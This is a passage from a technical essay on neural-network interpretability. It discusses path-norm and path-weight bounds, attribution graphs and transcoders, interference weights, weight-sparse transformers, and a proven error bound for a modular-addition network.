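Without the normalisation, absolute path weights bound the effect of switching off a ReLU unit. The output changes by at most the unit's activation times the total absolute weight of all paths from the unit to the output, by the same argument that bounds the Lipschitz constant by the path-norm.

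In the example, the paths from h2 to the output have a total absolute weight of 3. At (1, 0), h2 is 2, so deleting it can change the output by at most 6. The actual change is 4, but the path sum predicts only 2 because it leaves out paths through the inactive g1.

Attribution graphs have the same limitation, since they show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and found that features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A path bound would include suppressed features without such a comparison.

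The same argument could bound the total effect of everything pruned from a graph. Ameisen and colleagues don't compute such a bound. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. They describe these thresholds as only a rough guide to the influence lost.

There are several obstacles to a real bound. It would have to count paths through the millions of inactive features and assume that the attention patterns stay frozen. It also fails for the JumpReLU, because the activation jumps when a feature crosses its threshold. If the threshold is 1, a change of one millionth in the pre-activation can change the activation by 1. Transcoders with ordinary ReLUs, such as those of Dunefsky and colleagues, don't have this last problem.

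Even where the bound holds, it may be as uninformative as the path-norm bound for ResNet-18, because a sum over millions of features in many layers could exceed the real effects by as many orders of magnitude.

A more modest goal is to find scores that rescaling can't change, and influence is already such a score. Rescaling h1 by 10 multiplies its activation by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, so its outgoing edges stay the same. It also multiplies all its incoming edges by 10, but the normalisation cancels that factor.

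Virtual weights, however, do depend on scale. If we multiply a feature's encoder vector, bias and threshold by 10 and divide its decoder vectors by 10, the transcoder's output doesn't change, but every virtual weight into that feature becomes ten times as large. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the source feature's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. The resulting score doesn't depend on the source's scale but still depends on the target's.

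### Large weights that do nothing

The averaging is meant to deal with a separate problem, which is that almost every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two are never active together. This happens because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful for this reason are called interference weights.

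*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, ReLU neurons and no normalisation. The authors trained a transcoder on its MLP layer and rewrote the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. Like path weights, virtual weights are built from products of the original weights and can't vary independently. Removing one doesn't correspond to any change in the original parameters.

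They gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when it is removed. Both scores depend on the model's output, so rescaling a feature doesn't affect them.

When the model has to predict the final "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight makes the predictions slightly worse whenever it has any effect. Other routes outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN".

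In another example, a feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions. The positions also affect the feature through attention, in almost exactly the opposite way, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant bias. A sum of absolute path weights would count both in full, just as the path-norm counts the cancelling paths from x2 in the example network.

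Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the test loss of 3.38 by about 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. A path score based only on weight size would therefore be a poor guide to what to keep.

However, the pruned model is still far from readable. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, so a single-layer model would still have tens of millions of weights to interpret. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much. They think progress depends more on finding units that describe the model better than tokens and features do.

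### Models with few paths to begin with

We can also remove most of a network's paths during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A zero weight removes every path through it, so the number of paths falls much faster than the number of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues also widened their models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. If these weights are spread evenly, making every layer ten times as wide leaves each unit with a tenth as many connections. The number of paths through three successive matrices then falls by a factor of 100.

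For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss. The circuit that decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could trace them without choosing a prompt first.

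Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the text so far. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would cause the model to make errors. Both predictions were correct, which is stronger evidence than a graph that only explains an output after the fact.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. The models use GELU neurons, so the path sum is exact only with frozen factors. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the approach and found that the small circuits can misrepresent what the model computes. Circuit size is the number of connections, regardless of how large their weights are. Path weights would show whether a few of the remaining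 routes dominate.

### A proof that uses what the paths compute

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a useful bound for a small network by working out what its paths do together. The network is a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Its attention weights are fixed at 1/2, which makes it an ordinary ReLU network with 512 hidden units, and the sum over active paths is exact.

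Most hidden units work with a single frequency k and have their own angle φ. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the units with frequency k contribute approximately a sum of terms of the form

(fixed width) × ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ)

with an overall factor that depends on a − b. This is how we would estimate the area under a curve with rectangles, using one rectangle per unit. The exact area is (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

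To bound the error of this estimate, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two halves, using ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A single matrix describes the contribution of the z/2 half exactly, so the proof only needs to bound the error from the |z|/2 half. The slope of the curve for that half is never more than 2, whatever a, b and c are, so each rectangle's position and width are enough to bound the gap between it and the curve. Adding up these bounds, plus a term for inexact angles, bounds the error for all 59² = 3,481 input pairs without running the network on any of them.

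| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four bounds are below 1, so they are informative. They are still 11 to 16 times the actual errors, because the proof ignores that neighbouring gaps partly cancel. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from other random starts. In the 100 networks whose units matched the pattern most closely, 82 percent of the frequencies had small actual errors. For those frequencies, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

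The path-norm depends only on the sizes of the path weights, so it would be the same for any arrangement of the 512 units. This proof is tighter because it uses the arrangement, in which the angles are spread around the circle and each unit's output angle is twice its input angle. Someone had to discover that arrangement first, and nobody has found a comparable one in the MLP layers of a large language model.

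### A model of the model

Gao et al. and Yip et al. studied the networks' own weights. A transcoder is a separate network, so a path bound for it would describe the original only as far as the two agree. Even a transcoder that matched an MLP layer perfectly on its training text might use a different mechanism and behave differently on unusual inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole path with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the simpler graph misrepresents that process.

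Missing features are another problem. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. When the model refused a garbled request for malicious software, the researchers couldn't trace the refusal because almost every node on the request was an error node. Features can also be too specific. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no feature was active for all twelve.

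The graphs are also limited by frozen attention, because they don't explain why a head attended where it did. In one test, Haiku had to choose between 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year World War II ended. The graph traced the model's answer, "B", to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. A path bound with the same frozen attention would also miss this.

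One remedy is to explain each attention score by pairs of features, one for the query and one for the key, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Gao and colleagues say that Kamath and colleagues made progress on this in 2025, but that the resulting circuits are usually still complicated because the computation is spread across several heads.
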